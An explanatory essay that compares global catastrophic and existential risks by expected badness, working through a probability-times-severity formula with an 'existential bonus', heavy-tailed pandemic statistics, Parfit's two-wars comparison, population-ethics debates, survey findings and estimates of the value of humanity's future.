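# Comparing catastrophic and existential risks by expected badness

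## How probability and severity combine into expected badness

A global catastrophe is an event that does serious damage to human well-being across the world, such as a severe pandemic or a nuclear war. Governments and charities that want to reduce the risk of such events have to decide which risks to work on, but comparing them is difficult because they differ in both probability and severity. A common way to compare them is to multiply probability by severity, which gives each risk's expected badness. An event with a 1% chance of killing 100 million people has an expected badness of 1 million deaths, and so does an event with a 10% chance of killing 10 million. If an event could turn out in several ways, its expected badness is the sum of these products over all the outcomes.

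Engineers use the same quantity. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an online textbook, multiplies the probability of an unwanted event by its damage and notes that the result has a unit. Probability is usually given per year, so risk is measured in euros or deaths per year. The time unit is easy to forget with rare catastrophes, where one author may give a chance per year and another a chance per century.

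"Global catastrophe", "extinction" and "existential catastrophe" mean different things, though people often treat them as synonyms, which *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* tries to correct. Forecasters need a numerical threshold for a global catastrophe. A 2022 tournament, whose results the Forecasting Research Institute presented in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, set it at the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today means about 800 million people. Extinction is the end of the human species, though the tournament also counted a fall in population below 5,000. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) included both the annihilation of Earth-originating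 intelligent life and outcomes in which human life continues but can never become what it might have been. Philosophers still argue over the exact wording. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes for instance that humanity will die out eventually whatever happens, so extinction as such cannot be the test.

### Catastrophic rectangles

*Catastrophic rectangles* (2021), an Effective Altruism Forum post by a participant in the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative's summer research programme, represents each risk as a rectangle. The width is the probability of the event, the height is its badness, and the area is its expected badness. A tall, thin rectangle can have the same area as a low, wide one. The author drew the rectangles because people are bad at comparing products of probability and badness by intuition. The axes have no scale because the author made no claims about actual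 numbers.

The author adjusted the rectangles for existential outcomes. If a pandemic killed everyone alive, a count of deaths would give its rectangle a height of about 8 billion. The author thought this too low, since such an event would also destroy civilization for good, and so added an "existential badness bonus" to the height. The idea goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit's thought experiment about two wars. The author left open how large the bonus should be.

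Losing a wallet will not end civilization, but a pandemic, a nuclear war, a climate catastrophe or a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence might. The post therefore represents each of these four risks with two rectangles, one for catastrophes that humanity survives with its prospects intact and one for existential catastrophes. It then uses these pairs to show how different countermeasures change the total area.

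Bostrom had sorted risks in a similar way almost two decades earlier. He described the magnitude of a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be endurable or terminal, which gives a grid of six cells. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a fatal car crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. His example of a global, endurable risk is the thinning of the ozone layer, and existential risks are those that are both global and terminal. Bostrom's scheme allows probability to be added to the grid, but he did not multiply it by anything. The grid therefore classifies risks without measuring how much worse one cell is than another. Someone choosing between a likely endurable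 disaster and an unlikely terminal one needs that measure, and the rectangles depend on it too.

### The formula

With numbers on the axes, the pair of rectangles becomes a short formula:

expected badness = P × [(1 − q) × D + q × (X + B)]

- P is the catastrophe probability, the chance that a given kind of catastrophe happens in a stated period, for example before 2100.
- q is the existential share, the chance that the catastrophe, if it happens, turns out to be existential.
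- D is the average number of deaths in a catastrophe that is not existential.
- X is the number of deaths in an existential one.
- B is the existential bonus, the badness of an existential outcome beyond the deaths and suffering of people alive at the time.

The non-existential rectangle has width P × (1 − q) and height D, and the existential rectangle has width P × q and height X + B. Because q is conditional on the catastrophe, the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind is P × q, not q alone. For extinction, X is the whole population. For an existential catastrophe that most people survive, X could be far smaller, and nearly all of the badness would then have to come from B.

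Neither P nor q can be found by counting past cases, at least where the existential outcome has never happened, so both are degrees of belief. Bostrom was explicit about this and gave the first atomic bomb test as an example. Some people at the time worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which made the test an existential risk given what they knew, although physicists now know that this could not have happened. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) reserves the word "frequency" for the results of repeated trials and "probability" for a state of knowledge. It gives probability a definite meaning by comparison with a blindfolded draw from a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A person who is exactly as confident of some event as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower gives that event a probability of 0.632. The method works equally well for an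 event that can happen only once, but it does not make the person's confidence well founded.

B raises a different difficulty, because it measures the loss of humanity's future in the same unit as deaths. When an accident could cause more than one type of damage, such as loss of life and property, Kaplan and Garrick kept the types separate and plotted the risk as a surface over both. The formula above combines deaths and the loss of the future into one number. A bonus of 100 billion means the loss of that future is as bad as 100 billion deaths, and results that include the bonus are in "death-equivalents". Anyone who rejects this conversion can set B to zero and consider the probability of an existential catastrophe separately.

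### A worked example

Take an invented risk with P = 4%, q = 2%, D = 1 billion and X = 8 billion. The chance of a non-existential catastrophe is 3.92%, which at 1 billion deaths gives 39.2 million expected deaths. The chance of an existential one is 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250, and at 8 billion deaths this adds 6.4 million. Only the existential part changes as the bonus grows:

| Bonus (B) | Non-existential part | Existential part | Total | Existential part as a percentage of the total |
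|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.2 million | 6.4 million | 45.6 million | 14% |
| 41 billion | 39.2 million | 39.2 million | 78.4 million | 50% |
| 100 billion | 39.2 million | 86.4 million | 125.6 million | 69% |

With q at 2%, a non-existential catastrophe is 49 times as likely as an existential one, so the two parts are equal when the existential outcome is 49 times as bad, or 49 billion death-equivalents. Deaths account for 8 billion of these, and the bonus must make up the remaining 41 billion. P doesn't affect this result because it scales both parts equally. But the break-even bonus is very sensitive to q. It falls to 1 billion if q is 10% and rises to 491 billion if q is 0.2%.

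The bonus can also reverse the order of two risks. Suppose a second risk is a quarter as likely, with P = 1%, but much more likely to be existential if it happens, with q = 20%, and has the same D and X. Without a bonus, its expected badness is 24 million deaths, about half that of the first risk. With a bonus of 100 billion, it is 224 million, compared with 125.6 million for the first risk. The second risk ranks as worse once the bonus exceeds 18 billion. Two people who agree on every probability and death toll could therefore still disagree about which risk deserves attention first, because they chose different bonuses.

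### From rectangles to curves

All of this treats a catastrophe as if it came in exactly two sizes. A commenter on the 2021 post objected to this, giving the example of a pandemic that has a 10% chance of occurring. If it occurs, it has a 20% chance of killing 1 million people, a 10% chance of killing 5 million, a 1% chance of killing 100 million and a 0.1% chance of killing about 7 billion. The commenter wrote that showing this properly would require a curve. The author agreed, having already listed the shape of such a curve among the post's open questions. The commenter did not calculate the expected deaths, but the numbers show why the curve matters. If the pandemic occurs, these outcomes add up to 8.7 million expected deaths, and 7 million of those come from the outcome with a 0.1% chance.

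Kaplan and Garrick had described how to construct the curve forty years earlier, in a paper that drew heavily on nuclear reactor safety. The analyst lists the scenarios from mildest to worst, each with a probability and an amount of damage, then adds up the probabilities starting from the worst. The running total at each scenario is the chance of damage at least that great. Plotted against damage, these totals form a descending staircase. Kaplan and Garrick called a smooth line through the staircase the risk curve; insurers call it an exceedance curve. Kaplan and Garrick regarded the curve as the risk itself and thought the phrase "probability times consequence" misleading, because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent mishap whenever the products match.

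The rectangles and the curve are closely related all the same, because the area under an exceedance curve equals the expected damage. In the worked example, the chance of at least some given number of deaths is 4% for any number up to 1 billion, and 0.08% from there up to 8 billion. The area under the first step is 40 million and the area under the second is 5.6 million, which makes 45.6 million, as before. A pair of rectangles is thus a risk curve with only two steps. (A bonus lengthens the second step, so that it ends at 8 billion plus B.)

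Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017) calculated this area for influenza pandemics in *Pandemic risk*. They fitted an exceedance curve using historical records since the 1700s and modelled data for the most severe cases. The area came to about 720,000 deaths a year, most of them from rare, severe pandemics. Their method makes it possible to compare a severe influenza pandemic with the Ebola outbreak of 2013–2016, which killed about 11,300 people. They estimate that the pandemic would kill perhaps 2,500 times as many people, but it is much less likely in any given year.

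In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues later arrived at a higher estimate, an average of 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory pandemics, by simulating the next year 100,000 times. Their figure is higher partly because it covers new coronaviruses as well as influenza. They also warn against reading it as the toll of a typical year. In a hypothetical series of about seven years, they compare an endemic disease that kills at a regular rate with a pandemic that kills in a single spike. The two have similar annual averages, but a health ministry would prepare for them quite differently.

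In the formula, D is the average death toll over the part of the curve where outcomes are catastrophic but not existential. The death toll alone does not always determine whether an outcome is existential, because a world that lost 3 billion people might or might not recover. D also does not show how the outcomes are spread. It could be 1 billion because all the catastrophes kill about 1 billion people, or because many kill fewer and a few kill several billion.

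### Heavy tails and unstable averages

An average summarizes many hazards well. Deaths from falls off ladders vary from year to year, but no year will have a thousand times the usual number, so a decade of records gives a reliable mean. Pandemic death tolls, however, have a heavy tail, which means that very large events are rare but still frequent enough to account for most of the deaths.

An invented example shows the effect on D. Suppose that "catastrophe" covers any pandemic that kills at least 1 million people, and that a non-existential one has an 80% chance of killing 1 million, a 16% chance of killing 10 million, a 3.2% chance of killing 100 million and a 0.8% chance of killing 1 billion. The true average is 13.6 million deaths, of which 8 million comes from the last outcome. Now suppose a historian who does not know these chances has a record of 50 such pandemics. There is a 67% chance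 that the record contains no pandemic with a billion deaths, in which case the historian's average will typically be about 5.6 million, less than half the true average. If the record contains one, the historian's average will be about 25.5 million, nearly double the true average.

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics and pandemics from 429 BC onwards, each with more than 1,000 estimated deaths. The median toll was 76,000, while the mean was 4.9 million, about 64 times larger. When Cirillo and Taleb fitted a curve to the deadliest events, the estimated probability of larger tolls fell so slowly that the mean of the underlying distribution appeared to be infinite.

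In a power law, every tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor. If that factor is more than ten, each tenfold step adds less to the average than the one before, and the average stays finite. If the factor is less than ten, each step adds more, and the average grows for as long as the curve continues. A pandemic cannot kill more people than are alive, so Cirillo and Taleb rescaled the death tolls to put the world's population at infinity, fitted the tail on that scale and converted the result back. For events above 200,000 deaths, this gave a mean of 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the raw data. For all events, it gave 7 million instead of 4.9 million. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applied the same technique to 565 armed conflicts and put the true mean of war deaths at no less than 1.5 times the recorded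 mean. On this analysis, a plain average of past disasters tends to be too low.

Researchers disagree about how heavy the tail is. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, studied 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945 and measured each one's intensity as the fraction of the world population it killed per year. They too found a power law, in which a tenfold more intense epidemic is only about five times rarer. The influenza curve of Fan and colleagues falls much faster. Far out in its tail, a tenfold more severe pandemic is about 21 times rarer, so the mean is finite without any cap. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020), a reply to Cirillo and Taleb, argues that their data do not establish a power law. A truncated log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean and is not fat-tailed in their sense, produces simulated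 data that are statistically indistinguishable from the real epidemics. The record contains 72 events, only about a third of them in the fitted tail, which is probably too few to decide between the two distributions.

Setting a high threshold for what counts as a catastrophe avoids most of this problem for D. If a catastrophe must kill at least 800 million people and cannot kill more than 8 billion, D cannot be wrong by more than a factor of ten, and in practice the range is narrower. A power law as flat as the one Marani and colleagues found, applied to death tolls and cut off at 8 billion, would make D about 2.3 billion. A steep one, in which a tenfold larger event is a hundred times rarer, would make it about 1.5 billion. The 1 billion in the worked example is lower than both. Most of the uncertainty about the tail moves to P instead. The chance that a pandemic which has killed 100 million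 people goes on to kill 800 million is between 1 in 4 and 1 in 5 on the flat curve, but 1 in 64 on the steep one.

Existential outcomes lie even further out, where the curves are least reliable. In the simulations by Madhav and colleagues, the margin of error from sampling alone grows from 5–20% of the estimate to 40% or more toward the extreme end. Their model also relies on assumptions about how people and governments would behave in a pandemic far worse than any on record. They think these assumptions could be wrong in either direction, because governments might stop the disease early with large-scale quarantines, or society might collapse.

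## Why existential outcomes are given extra badness

The existential bonus rests on a thought experiment by Parfit. *Reasons and Persons* (1984) compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the first war, but he believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

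Counting only deaths gives the opposite answer. With 8 billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills 80 million more, so the first difference is 99 times as large as the second. The formula adds B to the badness of the second war, which makes the second difference 80 million plus B. This is greater than the first difference only if B exceeds 7.84 billion death-equivalents. For it to be "very much greater", as Parfit claimed, B has to be many times that.

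Parfit's reason was the amount of history that may still lie ahead. He wrote that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and that civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If all of that possible history lasted a day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second. The first war leaves 80 million people who might rebuild and continue that history, while the second leaves nobody. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* adds a condition on which the argument depends, that the survivors can recover. If they could never rebuild, the first war would also be an existential catastrophe, and most of the extra badness would apply to it too.

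Some philosophers do not accept the bonus. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts the positions into three groups. On equivalence views, extinction is only as bad as the deaths and suffering involved in bringing it about, so B is zero. On further-loss views, extinction also involves some other loss, so B is positive. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity no longer existed, which makes B negative.

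### Future lives and future achievements

Parfit thought two very different groups would agree with him. The first were classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the total amount of happiness. For them, extinction is so bad because it prevents all the happy lives people would otherwise have lived. On this view, B is roughly the number of lives lost multiplied by the average value of a life. With a billion years available, the number of lives could be enormous.

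During the Cold War, people argued about whether it was better to be "red or dead", that is, to live under Soviet rule or to die in a nuclear war. McMahan (1986) thought this question too narrow because it left out people in other countries and, perhaps more importantly, the effects of a nuclear war on future generations.

A utilitarian who counts future lives in this way has to believe that adding a happy person to the world makes it better, other things being equal. Many people who are horrified by the thought of extinction don't believe this.

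Parfit's second group placed little value on the sum of happiness and cared about what Henry Sidgwick had called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts and progress toward a just world community. The greatest achievements would probably come in future centuries, and extinction would prevent them. Parfit's example was ethics without religion. He thought that many people had studied it systematically only since about 1960, so it was the least advanced of the arts and sciences and had the most room for progress.

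This second ground does not require the utilitarian view about creating people. Discoveries need people to make them, but someone could value the discoveries while denying that each additional happy life improves the world. The extra badness would also grow differently with population, since a theorem needs to be proved only once and a future with twice as many people might not contain twice as much of what matters. This ground does require the belief that an achievement that never happens can be a loss even if nobody is left to miss it, and some people reject that as well.

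### Preserving humanity and its inheritance

Both of Parfit's groups were concerned with what the future would add, while other philosophers start from what already exists. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) contrasts the aim of maximizing the number of happy lives with the view that humanity has final value, or value for its own sake. On the second view, trying to keep humanity going is the appropriate response to that value. According to Fanciullo's *Why Prevent Human Extinction?*, Frick sees humanity as similar in this respect to natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. Someone who values a cathedral wants it to remain standing, without wanting there to be as many cathedrals as possible.

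Frick's view explains why the second war could be so much worse than the first. The first leaves 80 million survivors, so humanity still exists and could recover, as a damaged cathedral can be repaired. Humanity can last only if people keep having children, but the view does not require each happy child to make the world better.

It is less clear what has to survive. As *‘Humanity’* points out, people often talk about humanity as if it were a corporate entity separate from its members, and Frick leaves open what its survival would consist in. If humanity includes culture and institutions, a war could destroy it and still leave people alive. Frick's view also doesn't specify how many deaths would be as bad as the loss of humanity, so someone who accepts it still has to choose a value for B.

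Some people believe that the living owe something to past generations. Present people inherited their languages, institutions and scientific knowledge from people who often worked for the benefit of successors they would never meet. If this kind of inheritance comes with a duty to pass it on, extinction would end every such line of inheritance at once. In a related account, Scheffler (2012) argues in *The Afterlife* that people who take part in a tradition can see themselves as custodians of values they inherited and will hand down in turn. However, he is describing what people care about and does not use this account to show that anyone owes a debt to the dead.

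The difficulty with such a debt is that the dead may be beyond harm. Parfit discussed the painter Turner, who wanted his paintings to hang together in their own gallery. Parfit thought readers might find it implausible that failing to build the gallery more than a century after Turner's death is bad for Turner. If those readers are right, abandoning the projects of past generations does not harm the people who started them, and the duty would need some other basis, such as gratitude or the value of the projects themselves. Whatever its basis, the duty does not depend on any view about creating happy people.

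### What the living would lose

Scheffler's main argument concerns people alive now. He asks his audience to imagine that they will live out a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. Most people would be deeply dismayed, even though they would not live to see it. Part of the dismay would be for loved ones who would die early, so Scheffler turns to a second case, taken from a novel by P. D. James, in which humans have become infertile and nobody has been born for more than 25 years. Everyone can still live a full life, so nothing bad has happened if we count only premature deaths.

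Scheffler nevertheless expects that such a world would be full of apathy and despair. Cancer researchers, for instance, keep working even though they know a cure may come only after they are dead. If nobody were going to live after them, many would see much less point in their work. The same applies to political reform, writing for future readers and keeping up a tradition. He suggests more tentatively that even reading a novel or eating a good meal might be less satisfying. His "afterlife conjecture" is that many activities would lose their perceived value. By "afterlife" he just means that other people go on living after one's own death.

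He draws from this the surprising conclusion that, in some respects, the existence of strangers who have not yet been born matters more to people than their own survival does. Nobody regards it as a global emergency that everyone now alive will be dead in the not too distant future, but the absence of any further generations would be one.

Scheffler admits that the conjecture is hard to test. One objection is that people in the infertile world are distressed because they grew up expecting humanity to continue, so a generation that had always known it was the last might cope much better. Scheffler doubts this and thinks that such a generation would lack confidence in its activities from the start. People might also switch to projects that produce results within their own lifetimes. Mark Johnston's review of *Death and the Afterlife* in Boston Review raises a different worry, asking whether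 humanity is a Ponzi scheme. If each generation's activities are worthwhile only because another generation will follow, then the last generation's activities are not worthwhile, and perhaps neither are those of the generations that relied on it.

Scheffler's argument is about what matters to the living, so it does not need the claim that creating happy people is good. But the bonus it supports is limited. Even if losing all successors were as bad as death for each of the 8 billion people alive, which is surely an exaggeration, B would be 8 billion, only just above the 7.84 billion at which Parfit's second difference overtakes the first. A war that killed everyone within a day would also leave people no time to lose heart. Scheffler could reply that people care about what happens after their deaths whether or not they know about it, so a sudden end would still defeat much of what they worked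 for. He would probably be uncomfortable with the calculation itself. He thinks that few people faced with the end of the world would add up the lost happiness, subtract the torture and oppression that would also end, and check whether the result was positive.

### If creating happy people is optional

Philosophers who reject the utilitarian ground often do so because of cases much smaller than extinction. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, considers a third child whom Roberts could have had but never did. Even if that child would have been happy, it is hard to say who is worse off, because the child does not exist. If there is nothing wrong with not creating one happy person, it seems there may be nothing wrong with not creating billions.

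On person-affecting views, people are permitted but not required to create someone who would have a good life, other things being equal. The missing future lives then add nothing to B. The rest of B depends on how strict the view is. Someone who thinks an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody can count only losses to the living, such as those Scheffler describes, and possibly losses to the dead. Someone who applies the person-affecting idea only to welfare can also count the end of science or of humanity itself, and could still end up with a large bonus.

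The main reply uses Parfit's non-identity problem. Suppose a government chooses an energy policy that is convenient now but could cause a catastrophe in several centuries. The policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After enough time, nobody alive would have existed under the safer policy. If the catastrophe then kills many of them, but their lives were worth living, the policy was not worse for them, because they would otherwise never have been born. Most people still think the policy was a bad choice. Parfit concluded that the objection to it must appeal to the quality and quantity of the lives people live, not to what is good or bad for particular people. If a theory counts lives in this way, it is difficult to explain why it should not count the lives that extinction would prevent.

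Elliott Thornley develops this reply in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, a paper from the Global Priorities Institute at the University of Oxford. Narrow person-affecting views let someone create a person with a barely good life instead of a different person with a wonderful life, since neither could complain. Wide views require creating the person with the better life when the choice is between the two. But if the choices come one after the other, wide views allow someone to create the person with the barely good life and then decline to create the person with the wonderful life. This is the same result they forbid in a single choice. Thornley argues that no person-affecting view avoids both problems.

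A further problem is that "neutral" cannot simply mean "worth zero". Frick discusses an objection by the philosopher John Broome to the idea that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. It can be shown with three worlds, using invented welfare scores:

| World | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | never exists |
| 2 | 80 | 40 |
| 3 | 75 | 70 |

If adding Ben is neutral, World 2 is not worse than World 1. World 3 is better than World 2, because the same two people exist and Ben gains far more than Ann loses. So World 3 is not worse than World 1 either, since otherwise World 2 would also be worse than World 1. Yet World 3 differs from World 1 only in that Ann is worse off and Ben exists, and Ben's existence was supposed to be neutral. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy because it cancels out a real loss. Applied to extinction, it could cancel even the badness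 of 8 billion deaths. On such a view B has no definite value, so setting it to zero would be a misrepresentation.

The utilitarian alternative also has a problem. Adding up lives seems to lead to what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one in which everybody flourishes. He wanted a theory that solved the non-identity problem and avoided this conclusion, but wrote that he had not found one. Anyone who derives a very large B from the number of future people relies on the kind of addition that causes this problem.

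### If the future would be bad

The discussion so far has assumed that the future is worth having, so losing it can only make extinction worse. *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, a student thesis (Rozendal, 2019), states that a larger future population is good if the average moral value of a life is positive. If the average is negative, more lives make things worse, and extinction prevents harm that would otherwise occur.

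Even a small negative bonus would overturn Parfit's ranking. If B is below minus 80 million, the war that kills everyone is less bad than the war that kills 99%. If B is below minus 8 billion, extinction is also better than peace, even counting all the deaths.

Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that not everyone is sure extinction would be regrettable, and that Parfit returned to the question in 2011. Some of the doubt comes from human suffering. Another argument starts from an asymmetry many people find natural: we have a strong reason not to create a miserable person but no reason to create a happy one. If happy lives add no value and miserable lives subtract it, any long future will be bad overall, because it will contain at least some miserable lives. A second paper from the Global Priorities Institute denies that this follows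 from the asymmetry, and says the argument rests on a misunderstanding of what it means for a happy life to be neutral. For example, a happy life might be unable to make a populated world better than an empty one but still compensate for misery elsewhere in the populated world.

Animals make the sign of B harder to determine. Frick acknowledges in a note that humanity's longer survival might make the world worse because of animal suffering. People raise and kill tens of billions of farm animals a year, several for every human alive. If most of those animals have bad lives and their suffering counts for much, a future of happy humans could still be bad overall. But people could change how they produce food, so this suffering need not be permanent. Human extinction would also leave wild animals behind, and it is unclear whether they would be better or worse off.

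The philosopher Toby Handfield thinks the most important reasons for prolonging the species are partial ones, which come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. Impartial reasons may favour survival for a while, but he is reasonably confident that they will eventually favour ending the species sooner. Descendants of people alive today could then face a conflict between what they owe to one another and what would be best impartially. His argument does not show that extinction this century would be good, and B could be positive now even if he is right about the distant future.

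Since nobody knows how the future will go, B has to be an average over possible futures, weighted by their probability. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a good future worth 100 billion death-equivalents and a 20% chance of a bad one worth minus 200 billion. The average is 40 billion. If the bad future is worth minus 500 billion instead, the average falls to minus 20 billion. The bonus can therefore be negative even when the future will probably be good. However, a surviving humanity can sometimes correct its mistakes, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. How strongly this supports a positive bonus depends on whether a bad future could become permanent.

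### What people say when asked

Parfit guessed how most people would respond to his comparison, and psychologists later tested his guess. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. The better these participants expected the future to be, the worse they considered extinction. They were close to neutral on whether a new happy person makes the world better.

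For their main experiments, Schubert and colleagues changed Parfit's outcomes to no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the population and one that kills everyone. They chose 80% instead of 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the outcomes, and those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then chose whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two. Counted in deaths, the first difference is four times the second, so with today's population B has to exceed 4.8 billion for the second to be greater.

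Different groups of participants saw different versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences and told them that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe. The fourth described a utopian future without war, crime or sadness, which humanity would reach unless it went extinct. The table gives the percentage who judged extinction uniquely bad, meaning that they chose the second difference:

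| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People working to reduce existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples contained 1,251 Britons, 855 Americans, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. In the American sample, the increase in the sterilization version was not statistically significant.

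Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. The long-term reminder supports this, since a few sentences roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. The zebra result may have another explanation, which is that people already think of zebras as a species to conserve, much as Frick thinks of humanity, but think of humans as individuals. The utopia version changed several things at once. It told participants that the future would be wonderful and that humanity would recover from the smaller catastrophe, and it mentioned the permanent loss of human knowledge and culture. The original version didn't mention recovery, so some participants may have assumed that a catastrophe killing 80% would ruin civilization anyway. Their answers would then reflect a different forecast and wouldn't conflict with Parfit's values.

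The percentages also exclude everyone who ranked the three outcomes in another order, which in the original version was 17% of the British participants and 34% of the Oxford students. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that more people might therefore agree with Parfit after careful thought. This finding is only a correlation, and it doesn't show which answer is right.

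More recent surveys confirm that most people consider extinction bad. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) surveyed two American samples and one Chinese sample. Between 66% and 70% of participants answered that extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, 7–9% that it would be good, and 21–27% that it would be neither. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die. The first two are reasons for a bonus, while the third is a harm that the formula should count even when B is zero.

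These beliefs did not lead people to put extinction first. When American participants ranked eight social issues, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order. Its ranking varied more than that of any other issue. The median participant in another American sample thought the chance of extinction this century would have to reach 30% before preventing it should be society's highest priority. In a later experiment, Coleman and colleagues first asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it should be the top priority. Answering this question first lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it had no detectable effect on how participants would divide resources between extinction and current problems.

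## How large the extra badness should be

People who agree that extinction should be assigned extra badness can still disagree about the amount by a factor of a million. The most direct way to estimate it is to count the future lives that extinction would prevent and treat each one as equivalent to a death. Bostrom did this in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), using assumptions he considered conservative. Like Parfit, he supposed that the Earth will remain habitable for another billion years, and he added that at least a billion people could live on it sustainably. That gives 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of 100 years each, which is 1.25 million times the number of people alive today.

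A bonus of this size dominates the formula. In the worked example, the existential part would grow from 6.4 million to 8 trillion, while the non-existential part would stay at 39.2 million. Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least as much as saving 100 million lives. He regarded 10^16 as a minimum because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including both, he estimated at least 10^52 lives of ordinary length. These figures assume that the values of separate lives add up, and that a life counts equally no matter when it is lived or whether the person already exists.

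Physicists had faced a similar question about their own experiments. Before Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States started a new particle collider, some people worried that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could start a runaway reaction and consume the Earth. One group of physicists argued from observations of supernovae that the chance of this was below 1 in 50 million over the collider's ten years of operation, and called this a safe bound. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied the bound by the 6 billion people then alive, which gave up to 120 expected deaths. A second group's most cautious bound gave up to 60,000. Kent thought the collider would never have received political approval if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He stressed that these were upper limits and that the true risk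 was zero if current physics was right, but argued that the limits alone were not reassuring. The leader of a panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called the multiplication "absurd".

Kent first counted only people alive at the time. By comparison with British rules on radiation hazards, he argued that the acceptable risk of killing everyone should be far below 10^-15 a year. He then made what he called a crude calculation of the lost future. He assumed a population of 10 billion on Earth for a billion years and 100 years per life, which gives 10^17 lives. This made the catastrophe about ten million times as bad, so he lowered the acceptable risk to 10^-22 a year. His total number of lives is ten times Bostrom's only because he assumed ten times the population.

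### The effect of continuing risk

Both estimates assume that if humanity avoids one catastrophe, it will use all the time available. But another catastrophe could end it a century or a millennium later. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) allows for this with a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, which Thorstad extended. In the simplest version, every century of human existence has the same value v and the same risk r of an existential catastrophe. Every such catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it.

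Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

Each term is 1 − r times the one before, so the sum is a geometric series and equals the right-hand side. The future is worth 4v if the risk per century is 20%, 99v if it is 1%, and 999v if it is 0.1%.

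To turn this into a bonus, suppose each century contains 10 billion lives, so v is 10 billion. The people alive now are already counted in X, so B should cover only the centuries after this one. Because the risk never changes, the future looks the same from the start of the next century as it does from the start of this one, so B is also v(1 − r)/r. That makes the bonus 40 billion at a risk of 20%, 990 billion at 1% and about 10 trillion at 0.1%. The 40 billion bonus is just below the 41 billion at which the two parts of the worked example were equal. With Bostrom's population of 1 billion, a 20% risk gives a bonus of 4 billion. Parfit's claim that the second war is much worse than the first would then fail, since it requires a bonus well above 7.84 billion.

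Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, also objects to Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point. Bostrom's calculation applies this change to the chance of surviving the whole billion years, which makes it harder to achieve than it sounds. At a constant risk of 20% per century, the chance of lasting even 10,000 years is about 1 in 5 billion. For humanity to have a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk would have to stay below about 2 in a million per century for ten million centuries. People alive today can do little about the risk in most of those centuries.

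### Why probability and bonus are linked

Suppose an intervention removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival secures the value of this century and all that follow, which is v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The intervention is therefore worth f × r × v/r = f × v, whatever r is.

Halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% adds ten percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5v. Halving it from 2% to 1% adds one percentage point to the chance of a future worth 50v. Both are worth 0.5v, or half a century of human existence, and removing this century's risk entirely is worth only one century. But reducing risk by one percentage point is worth less when the risk is high. Going from 20% to 19% is worth 0.05v, while going from 2% to 1% is worth ten times as much.

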